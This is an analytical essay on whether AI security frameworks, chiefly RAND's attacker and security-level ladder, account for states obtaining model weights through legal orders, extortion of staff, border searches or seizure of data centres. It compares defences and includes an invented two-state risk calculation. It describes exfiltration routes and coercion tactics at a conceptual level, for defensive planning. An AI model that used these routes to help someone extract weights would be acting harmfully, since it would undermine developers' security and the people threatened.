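# Legal compulsion and physical coercion as ways for states to obtain AI model weights

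## What model weights are, and what it means to compel or coerce someone to hand them over

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. A state that wants the file can have hackers break into the server that holds it and copy it. It can also send an official to the company that owns the server, with an order that obliges the company to make the copy itself. The state gets the same file either way, but hackers have to get past the company's passwords, encryption and monitoring, while the official deals with the people who run those defenses.

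Legal compulsion means obtaining something by an order, law or licence condition that carries penalties for refusal. Physical coercion means obtaining it by force, detention or threats to harm a person or those close to them. People who work on AI security disagree about whether the usual frameworks for protecting weights account for either.

### The file, and why nobody can recall a copy

A large language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. Training starts with more or less arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the output, so the finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned.

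Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that someone who gets the weights avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are counted. To use a copy, its holder needs only computers and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND thought an outsider might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

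Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer (the company that trained the model and holds the weights) may not notice, and nothing it later does to its own file affects the copy. A developer that offers a model over the internet can block a customer or refuse a dangerous request, but it has no such control over someone who runs a copy on their own machines. A court can order that person to delete the file but has no good way to establish that no other copy exists. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A copy does lose value as newer models overtake it.

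Obtaining a model's weights differs from distillation, in which an outsider sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses several Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way over millions of exchanges. Someone who has the weights has the original model and doesn't need to train an imitation with only some of its abilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, similarly distinguishes weights from a stolen training method, because weights provide a capability that is ready to use without further research.

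### Who can reach the weights

Several kinds of people can normally get the file or something that opens it. Researchers and engineers run experiments on the model, and administrators manage the storage and encryption keys. A cloud provider may own the machines and the building. Executives can tell others to copy the file, even if they never touch it themselves.

The number of people with access to the weights depends on the developer. For a moderately well-defended developer, the third of five security levels, RAND suggested that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security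 officer. The weights could be stored on a cloud provider's machines, but no outside service should have access to them. One level lower, the whole relevant development team would have access. These are proposals and do not describe what any company does. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about them. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, and others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

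RAND put the size of frontier models at a terabyte or more. That is a lot to smuggle out over a monitored network, but a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The size is also little obstacle to an administrator who has approval to make the copy.

### RAND's ladder of attackers and defences

People usually discuss these protections using terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. It sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the operational capacity each should stop.

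| Operational capacity | Resources behind the operation | Who typically runs it | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1: likely stops OC1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most of OC2 |
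| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops OC3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | About 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most of OC4 |
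| OC5, top-priority operations | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure decades in the making | The most capable states, for a handful of targets | SL5: might plausibly stop most of OC5 |

RAND made weaker claims for its higher security levels. It described SL1 as a system that "can likely thwart" amateurs, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of the highest rank. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach for any developer and expected that achieving it would require help from the national security community.

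RAND ranks operations, so one country can appear at several levels. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for very few targets. By definition, an operation at one level has all the capacities of the levels below it. RAND acknowledged that this was a simplification, since attackers differ in funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and a single scale combines them all.

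OC4 and OC5 operations include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. RAND lists "legal cover" among the state resources they can draw on, but doesn't specify in its definitions what that includes. RAND also notes that most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign government is stealing weights in secret. It warns that protecting weights would be significantly harder for developers in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

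Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five capacities unchanged in July 2026. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five on the scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the scale as RAND's and attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. If the rating is right, both companies can probably keep out criminal groups but cannot count on keeping out a capable state's hackers. The rating does not show how either company would fare against an order or a threat.

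### Reach and hacking skill

Hacking skill is the ability to defeat technical protections without help from anyone with authorised access. Reach is the set of people, companies, devices and buildings that a state can get access to through compulsion or coercion.

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in one country, rents a data centre in a second, and employs an engineer whose parents live in a third. The first country is the home state, whose law governs the headquarters. The second is a host state, meaning any other state where the developer keeps servers, offices or staff. The third is neither, but it has some reach over the developer because its police can pressure the engineer's parents. A state's reach therefore depends on the developer, and changes when that developer opens an office, moves its servers or hires someone, whereas a state's hacking skill stays much the same whichever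 company it attacks.

A bribe is neither compulsion nor coercion, because the person can refuse it without penalty. An agent who takes a job at the developer to steal from it also falls outside both categories. When police break into a server under a court warrant, that counts as hacking, because nobody at the company cooperates. An order to weaken a login system or hand over an encryption key is legal compulsion, even if the word "weights" isn't in it.

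### Four routes

A state can use its power over a developer in four main ways. They differ in whose cooperation the state needs and in whether the developer would find out.

- Orders to the company. The state serves an order on the developer, or on another firm that holds the developer's files, such as a cloud provider. Someone in charge has to decide to comply, and an administrator has to make the copy. A developer that receives the order obviously knows of it, although a secret order (one that the recipient may not disclose) can confine the knowledge to a few members of staff. If a secret order goes to the cloud provider instead, the developer may never find out.
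- Pressure on people. Agents of the state threaten an employee, or the employee's relatives, with violence, detention or prosecution. The employee becomes a coerced insider: someone with legitimate access who acts for an outsider under threat. One such person is enough if one person can make a copy. Where copying takes several approvals, the agents need more people, or need the one they have to deceive colleagues. The developer learns of it if the employee speaks up or if monitoring picks up the copying.
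- Powers at the border. Officers search, copy or keep a traveller's laptop or phone. They often need the traveller to unlock it, but RAND cautions that a locked and encrypted device may still be vulnerable. A traveller will usually know that the device left their hands, and the developer knows only if the traveller reports it. From SL2 upwards RAND's benchmarks keep weights off laptops altogether, so at a developer that follows them the officers would get a password, a key or an open session, which is a step towards the weights.
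- Seizure of sites. Police or soldiers take control of an office or data centre and the machines in it. They need nobody's help to carry off the hardware, but they may need a key holder to read encrypted disks. The developer would notice the loss almost at once and might still not know whether anyone had managed to read the files.

States can combine legal compulsion with physical coercion. Police who hold encrypted disks have a reason to look for the engineer who has the key, and a traveller who refuses to unlock a phone may face detention.

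### Three views, and where they part

Some argue that the existing security levels already cover compulsion and coercion, because RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes extortion, pressure on organisations and armed seizure alongside hacking. On this view, a developer that truly reached SL4 or SL5 would have dealt with these threats too.

Others hold that compulsion and coercion need a separate measure. A state with mediocre hackers may have a developer's data centre, or an engineer's family, within its borders, and a single scale would then understate the threat it poses.

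A third position is that lawful government demands are not attacks. On this view, security exists to stop unauthorised access, and a company that objects to what its government may lawfully demand should take the matter to a court or a legislature.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. A single ladder that merges states' reach with their hacking skill loses little if states with great reach nearly always have great skill as well, but it will misjudge some states badly if they often have one without the other. The disagreement is also about whether controls against thieves and disloyal staff still work when a state gives the order to the people who operate them, and whether a developer can arrange its systems so that nobody in the company is able to comply. The case for leaving lawful demands out of security depends on whether the laws extend to a file of model weights, whether a court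 can refuse the request, and whether the developer may tell anyone about it. It also depends on which state makes the demand, since a developer may accept the authority of its home state and still regard the same demand from a host state as theft.

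## The view that existing security levels already cover compulsion and coercion

The case for a single ranking starts from the fact that it covers whole operations, not just hacking. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the operational capacities at OC4 and OC5 include spies, physical operations and state resources "such as legal cover". RAND's 38 attack vectors (techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights) range from unpatched software to threats against an employee's family and soldiers in the data centre. If SL4 and SL5 stop most operations of that kind, a developer that reaches them has already addressed the risk that a state will threaten its staff or storm its building.

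A developer also cannot reach a high level through computer security alone. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in defences against another, such as human intelligence or physical access. A company with excellent software defences but no protection against threats to its employees would not be at SL4.

A single scale also has practical advantages. Several developers have published policies that promise stronger security for more capable models, and those promises mean little unless people agree on what "stronger" means. RAND noted that organisations that set their own requirements can end up with very different ideas of what it takes to stop the same attacker. It accepted some loss of detail to get a common vocabulary, and told readers to pick the closest category and adapt their defences where their own threats differ. A developer worried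 about a state with weak hackers and powerful police could then treat that state as OC4 because of its legal powers, without needing a new scale.

The words "legal cover" are weak evidence for this view. They may mean the power to issue orders, but could equally mean that a state will not prosecute its own agents. The list of attack vectors is stronger evidence.

### Extortion, leverage and force on RAND's list

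RAND included a technique if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. Five of these techniques directly concern compulsion and coercion.

Extortion covers threats of physical, legal or financial harm. A state can threaten to jail an employee or go after their friends and family. At the extreme, RAND mentions arresting relatives, or kidnapping and torturing them. Attackers can also create leverage by persuading someone to copy one harmless-looking file, then telling them this was a serious offence and threatening to report it unless they keep helping. The attackers don't have to admit that they work for a state. As an example of extortion, RAND cites an accusation, reported in 2024, that Russia made Ukrainian intelligence officers spy for it by threatening to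 kill their families.

In an organizational leverage attack, the attacker builds up financial or legal leverage over the company, for instance through an investment that looks innocent at first, and later uses it to force the company to give access. The company may not notice. For example, an investor could promote a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. RAND's example is the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, used its ordinary business with American firms to steal trade secrets.

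Of the entries on RAND's list, organizationally approved access comes closest to an official order. Some or all of the company's leaders know about the access and cooperate. RAND writes that an attacker can pay the company for this, often covertly. Such a payment is not compulsion if the company is free to refuse it. But RAND's example is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used in the late 1990s and early 2000s to monitor internet traffic with a court's authorisation. The list therefore includes demands backed by a court, but the description is only two sentences long, and RAND does not discuss what happens if the company objects.

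The other two entries concern force. In an armed break-in, trained agents drug the guards or use violence to get inside. RAND cites a break-in at a Chicago data centre, the fourth there in two years, in which thieves incapacitated a guard and took servers. Only states and exceptionally large criminal organisations could carry out a military takeover. RAND thinks it "not too difficult" for them, but expects enormous costs and probably serious retaliation. Its example is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

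RAND also discusses state power under other headings, so it did not think only about hackers. In an entry on devices away from the office, it observes that states often get into people's devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection. In its discussion of supply chain attacks, it notes that governments may legally require a supplier to undermine security, or may have a secret agreement with the supplier.

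### What the feasibility scores mean

RAND scored every vector from 1 to 5 at each operational capacity. It assigned defences against a vector to the lowest security level where the vector scored above 1 at the matching operational capacity. RAND used this rule as a guide and adjusted the results in discussion with experts. The last column below applies the rule to the five vectors.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences should start at |
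|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 |
| Organizational leverage attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The scores are for a single operation against a single arbitrary target, which RAND assumed to be an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps must follow. The estimate also includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks. Where a category contains very different attackers, the score is for the one best at that attack.

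A score of 4 for extortion at OC4 therefore means that one state operation has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting closer to a barely protected company's weights by threatening someone. It does not measure how often the same operation would fail against a company at SL4. The scores show that RAND took these threats seriously, but whether the single-ranking view holds also depends on the controls.

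The row for extortion does support using a single scale of security levels. The score is the same at OC3 and OC4, presumably because a well-organised gang can threaten an engineer about as effectively as a spy agency. A developer at SL3 has to deal with threatened employees whether or not a state is interested in it. The scores of 1 at OC1 and OC2 are harder to reconcile with the description, where RAND points out that a petty criminal could look up someone's address and threaten them with a knife. Perhaps the experts thought that amateurs could make such a threat but rarely would.

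RAND interviewed 32 experts: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. None of these groups is made up of lawyers. RAND first asked for estimates, then showed the experts its tentative scores and invited corrections, then held workshops where they could debate each other. Most commented on a minority of the vectors. The published figures are rough averages, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" because some people gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND set aside opinions that known cases contradicted.

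The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks. Their answers on human intelligence, physical access and supply chains varied widely, and across all vectors they agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The scores that matter most for compulsion and coercion are therefore among those the experts agreed on least. RAND printed only one number in each cell, so a reader cannot tell whether the 3 for organizational leverage at OC4 means most experts said 3 or some said 1 and others 5.

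### The controls that would have to work

The best argument for this view is that many of RAND's controls work regardless of why an employee misbehaves. SL3 requires multiparty authorization, under which several people must approve a sensitive action. An engineer therefore can't copy the weights alone, whether they want money or their parents are in danger. At this level, people and automated systems also watch for unusual activity. The company runs an insider threat programme and pays outside specialists to test it.

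SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight storage. It also calls for vetting investors and others in positions of influence, which guards against the organizational leverage attack. At SL5, nobody gets unsupervised access, and the company proactively protects its executives and the people who handle sensitive material. This protection addresses the threat itself, while the other measures only make a threatened person less useful to an attacker. RAND mentions relatives in its description of extortion but not in its overview of SL5.

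Guards, logged entry and locked rooms deter burglars. RAND calls for more guarding at SL4 and still more at SL5, but no private guard force will stop an army. SL5's irrecoverable key policy might help because it rules out any alternative way to retrieve an encryption key, which could leave soldiers with disks they cannot read. Whether it would also defeat a government order to the company depends on who can still use the keys in normal operation.

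These controls do much less against organizationally approved access. Multiparty authorization exists to stop one person from acting against the company's wishes. If the chief executive has decided to comply with an order, the company can collect the approvals, and the senior executive whose signature RAND recommends requiring for every full copy will sign. The insider threat programme reports to the same management. SL4 requires a security team that can refuse to compromise security for other stakeholders, which could at least slow an unwilling company's surrender of the weights. But the company can normally take that power back, and the team is subject to the same law as everybody else. Only controls that the company cannot override, such as hardware limits or keys that nobody can recover, have much chance of stopping a transfer it has decided to make.

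RAND's experts also disagreed about whether the upper levels would work as intended. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Recent reports put the leading developers at about SL3, so most of the controls described here remain proposals even for them.

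### Insiders, crime syndicates and states

OC3 counts against the objection that one scale cannot cover both hacking skill and reach, because it already groups attackers who differ in a similar way. It includes crime syndicates with skilled hackers and no access, as well as disgruntled researchers who may have plenty of access but no hacking skill. RAND put them together because robust defences against either require a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures against both, so a developer that implements all of them does not have to know which kind of attacker it will face.

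The same reasoning would justify putting a state that hacks and a state that compels at one level if defending against them costs about the same. If a state's hackers are no better than a criminal gang's and it has no connection to the developer, SL3 should be enough. But if the developer rents a data centre in that state, the police can seize the servers, and the developer needs something like the irrecoverable keys of SL5 or a data centre in another country. The cost of defence is very different in these two cases, even though the state's hackers are equally good.

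The cost of defending against a state's police depends on where a developer has its offices, servers and staff, and moving a small sales office is much easier than moving a headquarters. The cost of defending against insiders and crime syndicates varies less between developers, because every developer has employees and any developer can attract criminals. RAND can therefore reasonably assign that pair a single cost and a single security level.

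A developer could avoid the difficulty by aiming for SL5 regardless of how skilled the state's hackers are. A single scale of security levels would then be enough, but the developer would pay for expensive defences against hackers it does not face. For a developer that hopes to stop at SL3 or SL4, the argument from comparable cost works only if the states that can compel or coerce it also have skilled hackers. RAND comes close to assuming this in its definitions, since each category includes all the capacities of the ones below, and legal cover first appears alongside a team of 100 professionals and "vast infrastructure".

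### Two frameworks from 2026

If the existing security levels did cover compulsion and coercion, later work based on them might be expected to develop that coverage. RAND's follow-up on research know-how keeps most of it. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, drawing on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and later interviews. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by sending in their answers. Extortion, organizational leverage, armed break-in and military takeover remain. The list also adds seduction, risks from former employees and elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation).

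The participants considered human intelligence the most important category of threat, but much of their worry was about employees letting something slip at a conference or a party, which has little to do with coercion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a more relevant measure, restricting researchers' travel, among those likely to change how organisations work at the fourth and fifth levels. Keeping people with valuable knowledge out of certain countries gives those countries less opportunity to compel or coerce them, whatever the restriction's original purpose. A tiered framework can evidently include such measures.

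The new list omits organizationally approved access, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not explain the omission where they present the list. One possible reason is that they define an attack vector as a method of acquiring insights "without authorization". They apply the phrase to the transfer and not to a person's login rights, so an employee with legitimate access who passes secrets to an outsider still counts as an attacker. When the company's leaders approve the transfer, it is much less clear that anyone lacks authorisation. If that was the reason, the follow-up has moved towards the position that lawful demands are not attacks.

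There are more ordinary explanations for the removal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues required each vector to need different security measures from the others, and they may have decided that organizational leverage already covered this one. The new list also drops several other entries from 2024, including password cracking and intentional backdoors. Still, an official order fit most clearly under the entry with the court-authorised wiretap, and the new list has no direct replacement for it.

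*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what the highest level, SL5, would require in practice. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and security staff from several of those companies contributed. Its threat model uses the scale of RAND's OC5. The standard is mainly intended for developers close to automating AI research, whose models other states would badly want to acquire or to keep from their rivals.

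The draft's list of attack vectors covers insider threats, supply chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side-channel attacks (which read secrets from traces such as electromagnetic emissions) and inputs designed to compromise AI systems. It does not include legal compulsion, extortion or any other form of coercion. The closest reference is a passage that Thiergart and colleagues quote from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about considering foreign ownership, control or influence when reviewing a supplier.

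A threatened employee could fall under "insider threats", and the draft contains detailed rules for vetting and monitoring staff. It is also deliberately incomplete, because Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on measures that companies must plan years in advance and intend to add many more. That only partly excuses the omission of legal compulsion, because companies must also choose a data centre's country years in advance. The draft lists fences, building access and other layers of protection for companies to consider when they select a site, but not which government will have authority over it.

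The omission matters because the design defends well against an intruder or one coerced employee, but not against a company acting under orders. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, with hardware that limits outgoing data so tightly that a thief could not remove the weights over the network in any useful time. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, and operations on the weights need two authorised people, but a company under orders could have two such people prepare a disk.

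### RAND's assumption of a covert foreign state

RAND says its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, which is the most important limit on the single-ranking view. It warns that protection will be "significantly harder" for developers in countries whose intelligence services have used state power "on their own soil".

This concession affects the scores as well as the defences. The scores include an attacker's willingness to act, so fear of exposure and retaliation lowers them. A foreign army that seized an American data centre would risk a war, which helps to explain why military takeover gets only a 2 at OC5. In one of RAND's examples, Myanmar's soldiers took no comparable risk when they entered data centres in their own country. Their success is evidence that a military takeover is possible, but RAND mostly assessed the danger from states acting secretly abroad, so its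 score is a poor guide to how likely a takeover is at home. The same problem applies to its Carnivore example, in which the FBI used its powers inside the United States.

RAND words the caveat narrowly. It concerns developers "based in" such countries, so it does not directly mention developers headquartered in one country with a data centre in another. The same logic applies to them, because the host state's police are also on their own soil. The caveat refers to cyber and physical operations but omits legal orders. It also singles out countries whose services have a history of such behaviour, although a government can have the power to seize a server or compel a company long before using it against an AI developer.

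RAND lists the caveat among reasons why the assessments may underestimate the threat, alongside undiscovered attack techniques and operations that never became public. It does not concede that compulsion needs a separate scale. "Harder" could mean only that a developer should aim for a higher level than it otherwise would. But that advice is difficult to follow at the top levels, because a developer cannot easily rely on its home state for protection against that same state. RAND expects SL5 to require help from the national security community, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need government involvement to vet their staff adequately.

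RAND's single scale of security levels is therefore most convincing when the threat is a foreign state that works in secret and has to coerce employees one at a time, and least convincing when it is a home or host state that can openly order the company to act. RAND offers no adjusted scores for the second case, so a developer facing such a state cannot use the scale to tell which level, if any, would be enough.

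## The view that compulsion and coercion need their own measure

One way to fill this gap in RAND's scale is to rate each state separately on its hacking skill and its power over the particular developer. The argument is that a state skilled at hacking may have little power over the developer, or the reverse, and that many defences against hackers don't stop someone with authorised access who is acting under orders.

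No published work on AI security seems to make this argument in full. The closest is *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), which begins a nine-month project at Brookings, an American policy research organisation. It lists weight theft and jurisdiction as separate risks of building abroad. Jurisdiction is a risk because the host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. The project is meant to map how these powers vary between countries, from close allies to adversaries. The paper does not propose a second scale for attackers, so the rest of the argument has to come from fields such as corporate security and anonymous communication.

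### Reach depends on the target

Unlike its hacking skill, a state's legal and physical reach depends on the target. A developer with no staff, servers, owners or business in a country can usually ignore an order from that country's courts. If the developer rents a data centre there the following year, the police can seize its servers.

RAND's scores assume an average technology company as the target, so they suit hacking better than a state's legal or physical reach. Companies use much of the same software, which makes an average useful for assessing hacking. But if a state has one developer's servers on its territory and no connection to another developer, an average of its reach over the two would be inaccurate for both.

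Corporate security staff have long asked about location for this reason. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes how the chip maker Intel sorts possible attackers into 22 types. One sample question for assessors is whether the company's assets are in a country that people consider corrupt. Assessors use the answer to decide how much weight to give to government attackers.

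A home state can have great power over an AI developer without hacking it. According to Baker McKenzie's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, the US Department of Commerce ordered a leading AI developer on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after receiving a report of a way around the models' safeguards. The order concerned the use of the models and not their weights, but a government without power over the developer could not have enforced it.

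States can also extend their legal reach through other states. Jaggard, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *20,000 In League Under the Sea*, examined how a state might use mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's, to extend its surveillance of Tor. Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through volunteers' computers. The same treaties may let a state reach a developer that avoids its territory but keeps servers in a treaty partner's. However, Gallagher, Barradas and Santos (2023), in *Rethinking Realistic Adversaries for Anonymous Communication Systems*, point out that states distrust each other, and that a partner may refuse a request or supply altered data.

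### When neither state ranks above the other

One attacker dominates another if it is at least as strong on every measure and stronger on at least one. A defence that stops the dominant attacker should also stop the other. If each attacker is stronger on a different measure, neither dominates, and a defence that stops one may fail against the other.

A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. A ladder such as RAND's is a total order, so one of any two rungs is always higher. Turning a partial order into a ladder requires deciding which attacker in each unranked pair to place higher. The resulting ladder looks the same as one in which every step is a real increase in strength.

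A real example is the matrix in *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. It describes eight levels of attacker, with level 1 the most dangerous, and rates each on seven attributes, including cyber knowledge, "kinetic" knowledge (skill in physical attacks) and access. Level 2 has high kinetic knowledge and medium cyber knowledge, while level 3 has the reverse. Level 2 can also spend longer on an attack, but the two levels have the same ratings otherwise.

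Level 3 ranks above level 2, but neither is more dangerous in every respect. The same is true of levels 4 and 5 and of levels 6 and 7, so this affects three of the seven neighbouring pairs. Duggan and colleagues say only that each step up is "in general" more dangerous. That is reasonable as a judgement of overall danger, but a facility that has prepared for level 2's physical attacks cannot assume that it is safe from level 3's better hackers.

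### An invented example with two states

Suppose two states want the same developer's weights. State A has excellent hackers but almost no connection to the developer, so its probability of success is 0.30 by hacking and 0.01 by compulsion. State B has mediocre hackers, but the developer has staff and servers there, so its probability of success is 0.03 by hacking and 0.25 by compulsion. These figures are invented.

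If the two routes are independent, a state fails only when both routes fail. With *h* for the probability of success by hacking and *c* for compulsion, the combined risk is:

1 − (1 − *h*) × (1 − *c*)

For state A, this gives:

1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.01) = 1 − 0.70 × 0.99 = 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, or 30.7%

The same formula gives 27.3% for state B. The developer can make hacking ten times less likely to succeed by spending money on technical controls, or do the same for compulsion by moving staff, servers and keys out of the states' reach. The last column shows the risk that at least one state gets the weights if both try independently.

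| Defences | State A | State B | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30.7% | 27.3% | 49.6% |
| Technical controls | 4.0% | 25.2% | 28.2% |
| Less within reach | 30.1% | 5.4% | 33.9% |
| Both | 3.1% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

On a single scale of overall risk, A ranks slightly above B. A developer that relied on this ranking would buy technical controls against A and expect them to protect against the lower-ranked B too. Those controls would reduce the risk from A by more than 26 percentage points, but the risk from B by only about two.

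The assumption of independence matters little here. A's risk would be 30% and B's 25% if the two routes overlapped as much as possible, and 31% and 28% if they never succeeded together. A more serious simplification is that each defence affects only one route. Requiring several people to approve a copy hinders both a hacker with one stolen password and a state that has threatened one engineer. A state that can no longer hack its way in might also put more effort into finding employees with relatives in its territory.

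The example proves only that a single ranking can mislead. How often it does so depends on how many real states resemble B.

### When the person who opens the lock is authorised

A hacker who gets to the weights has usually done something the system was meant to prevent, such as using a stolen password or exploiting a bug. An employee acting under an order or a threat may not need to. Suppose an administrator whose job includes making backups has to copy the weights for a government. The administrator logs in normally, and the storage system decrypts the file, as it does for any authorised user. The log correctly records a backup. Intrusion detection software looks for known attacks or unusual behaviour, so it may not flag the copy.

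A large copy at an odd hour could still set off an alarm, but the alarm helps only if management has not already agreed to the copy. The defences that remain useful either limit what authorised people can do or keep them and their keys beyond the state's reach.

Researchers who design private communication systems have treated compulsion as a separate problem for years. Danezis's *Designing and Attacking Anonymous Communication Systems* examines an anonymous email system against known cryptographic attacks, then assesses such systems against a "compulsion threat model". *Wink* (2022) lists an adversary's power to make users hand over keys and transcripts alongside its power to get into their devices. The paper describes a messaging system whose users can surrender some keys and plausibly deny using others.

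*Ask for Alice* (2023) compares its adversary to an insider with full access to a device, but adds a capability that comes from being physically near the user. One known countermeasure is a second password that appears to work normally but secretly signals distress. It could be very useful to an employee under threat, though it is useless against a hacker.

These countermeasures only partly work for model weights. A distress password could warn a developer that someone is coercing an engineer, but it would be pointless if the order went to the chief executive. Denial would not work, since a company that sells access to a model cannot pretend it has no weights.

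There is also evidence against treating compulsion separately. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018), on storing cryptographic keys on a server, uses one adversary model for a hacker who has taken over the server, a malicious employee and an operator under pressure from law enforcement. All three can run any program on the machine. If the design withstands anyone with that much control, neither the operator's motives nor the distinction between skill and reach matters.

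But the design relies on a sealed area of the processor that keeps secrets even from the server's operator. *Keys in the Clouds* concedes that a well-funded adversary with direct physical access might break into it. Police in the host state could get that access with a warrant, but a foreign hacker would struggle to get it. The three attackers are therefore equivalent only while the hardware stays secure, and the host state has the best opportunity to attack it.

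### Attacker schemes with separate attributes

Intel's library is the clearest precedent for describing attackers on several measures. It gives each type of attacker values for eight attributes: intent, access, desired outcome, legal and ethical limits, resources, skill, objective and visibility. The types include the "Legal Adversary", an opponent in legal proceedings who stays within the law and may obtain company data that way, and the "Corrupt Government Official", who misuses a public position to acquire company resources. In 2016, Casey wrote on a mailing list of the standards body OASIS that the team had found no existing system that described attackers "objectively and orthogonally", meaning on attributes that do not overlap.

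RAND knew of this tradition. Its list of the ways attackers differ cites STIX, an OASIS standard for exchanging information about cyber threats. The standard's section *Attack Resource Level* uses a scale of resources taken from Intel's library, which runs from a lone individual to a government.

However, neither Intel's library nor Sandia's matrix measures reach separately. Intel's "limits" attribute records which laws an attacker is willing to break, but a state that issues orders is using the law. A ministry with a valid order is not corrupt, and it may not need legal proceedings against the company. Sandia's "access" attribute covers both "blackmail and coercion" and breaking into a poorly protected network, so a state that threatens employees could get the same score as one that hacks. Sandia also rates access as a property of the attacker, regardless of where the target's people and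 buildings are.

Both schemes partly assume that power and skill go together. Casey gives any attacker with a government's resources at least expert skill. In Sandia's matrix, only level 1 has high access, and it also has the highest rating on every other attribute. State B would fit poorly in either scheme. The schemes are good evidence that experienced analysts found one scale too crude, but much weaker evidence that reach is the measure to add.

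Gallagher and colleagues come closer by separating an adversary's direct influence, meaning traffic it can observe or alter itself, from its indirect influence, meaning information it gets through a third party. Their example is the US National Security Agency, which has collected data both with malware and from internet companies through its PRISM programme. Each method has its own costs. Of 44,269 requests to the court that oversees American foreign intelligence surveillance between 1979 and 2022, 2,068, or about 5%, had to be modified. So even a court that rarely obstructs requests causes some expense and delay, and a state's hacking budget is a poor measure of that expense and delay.

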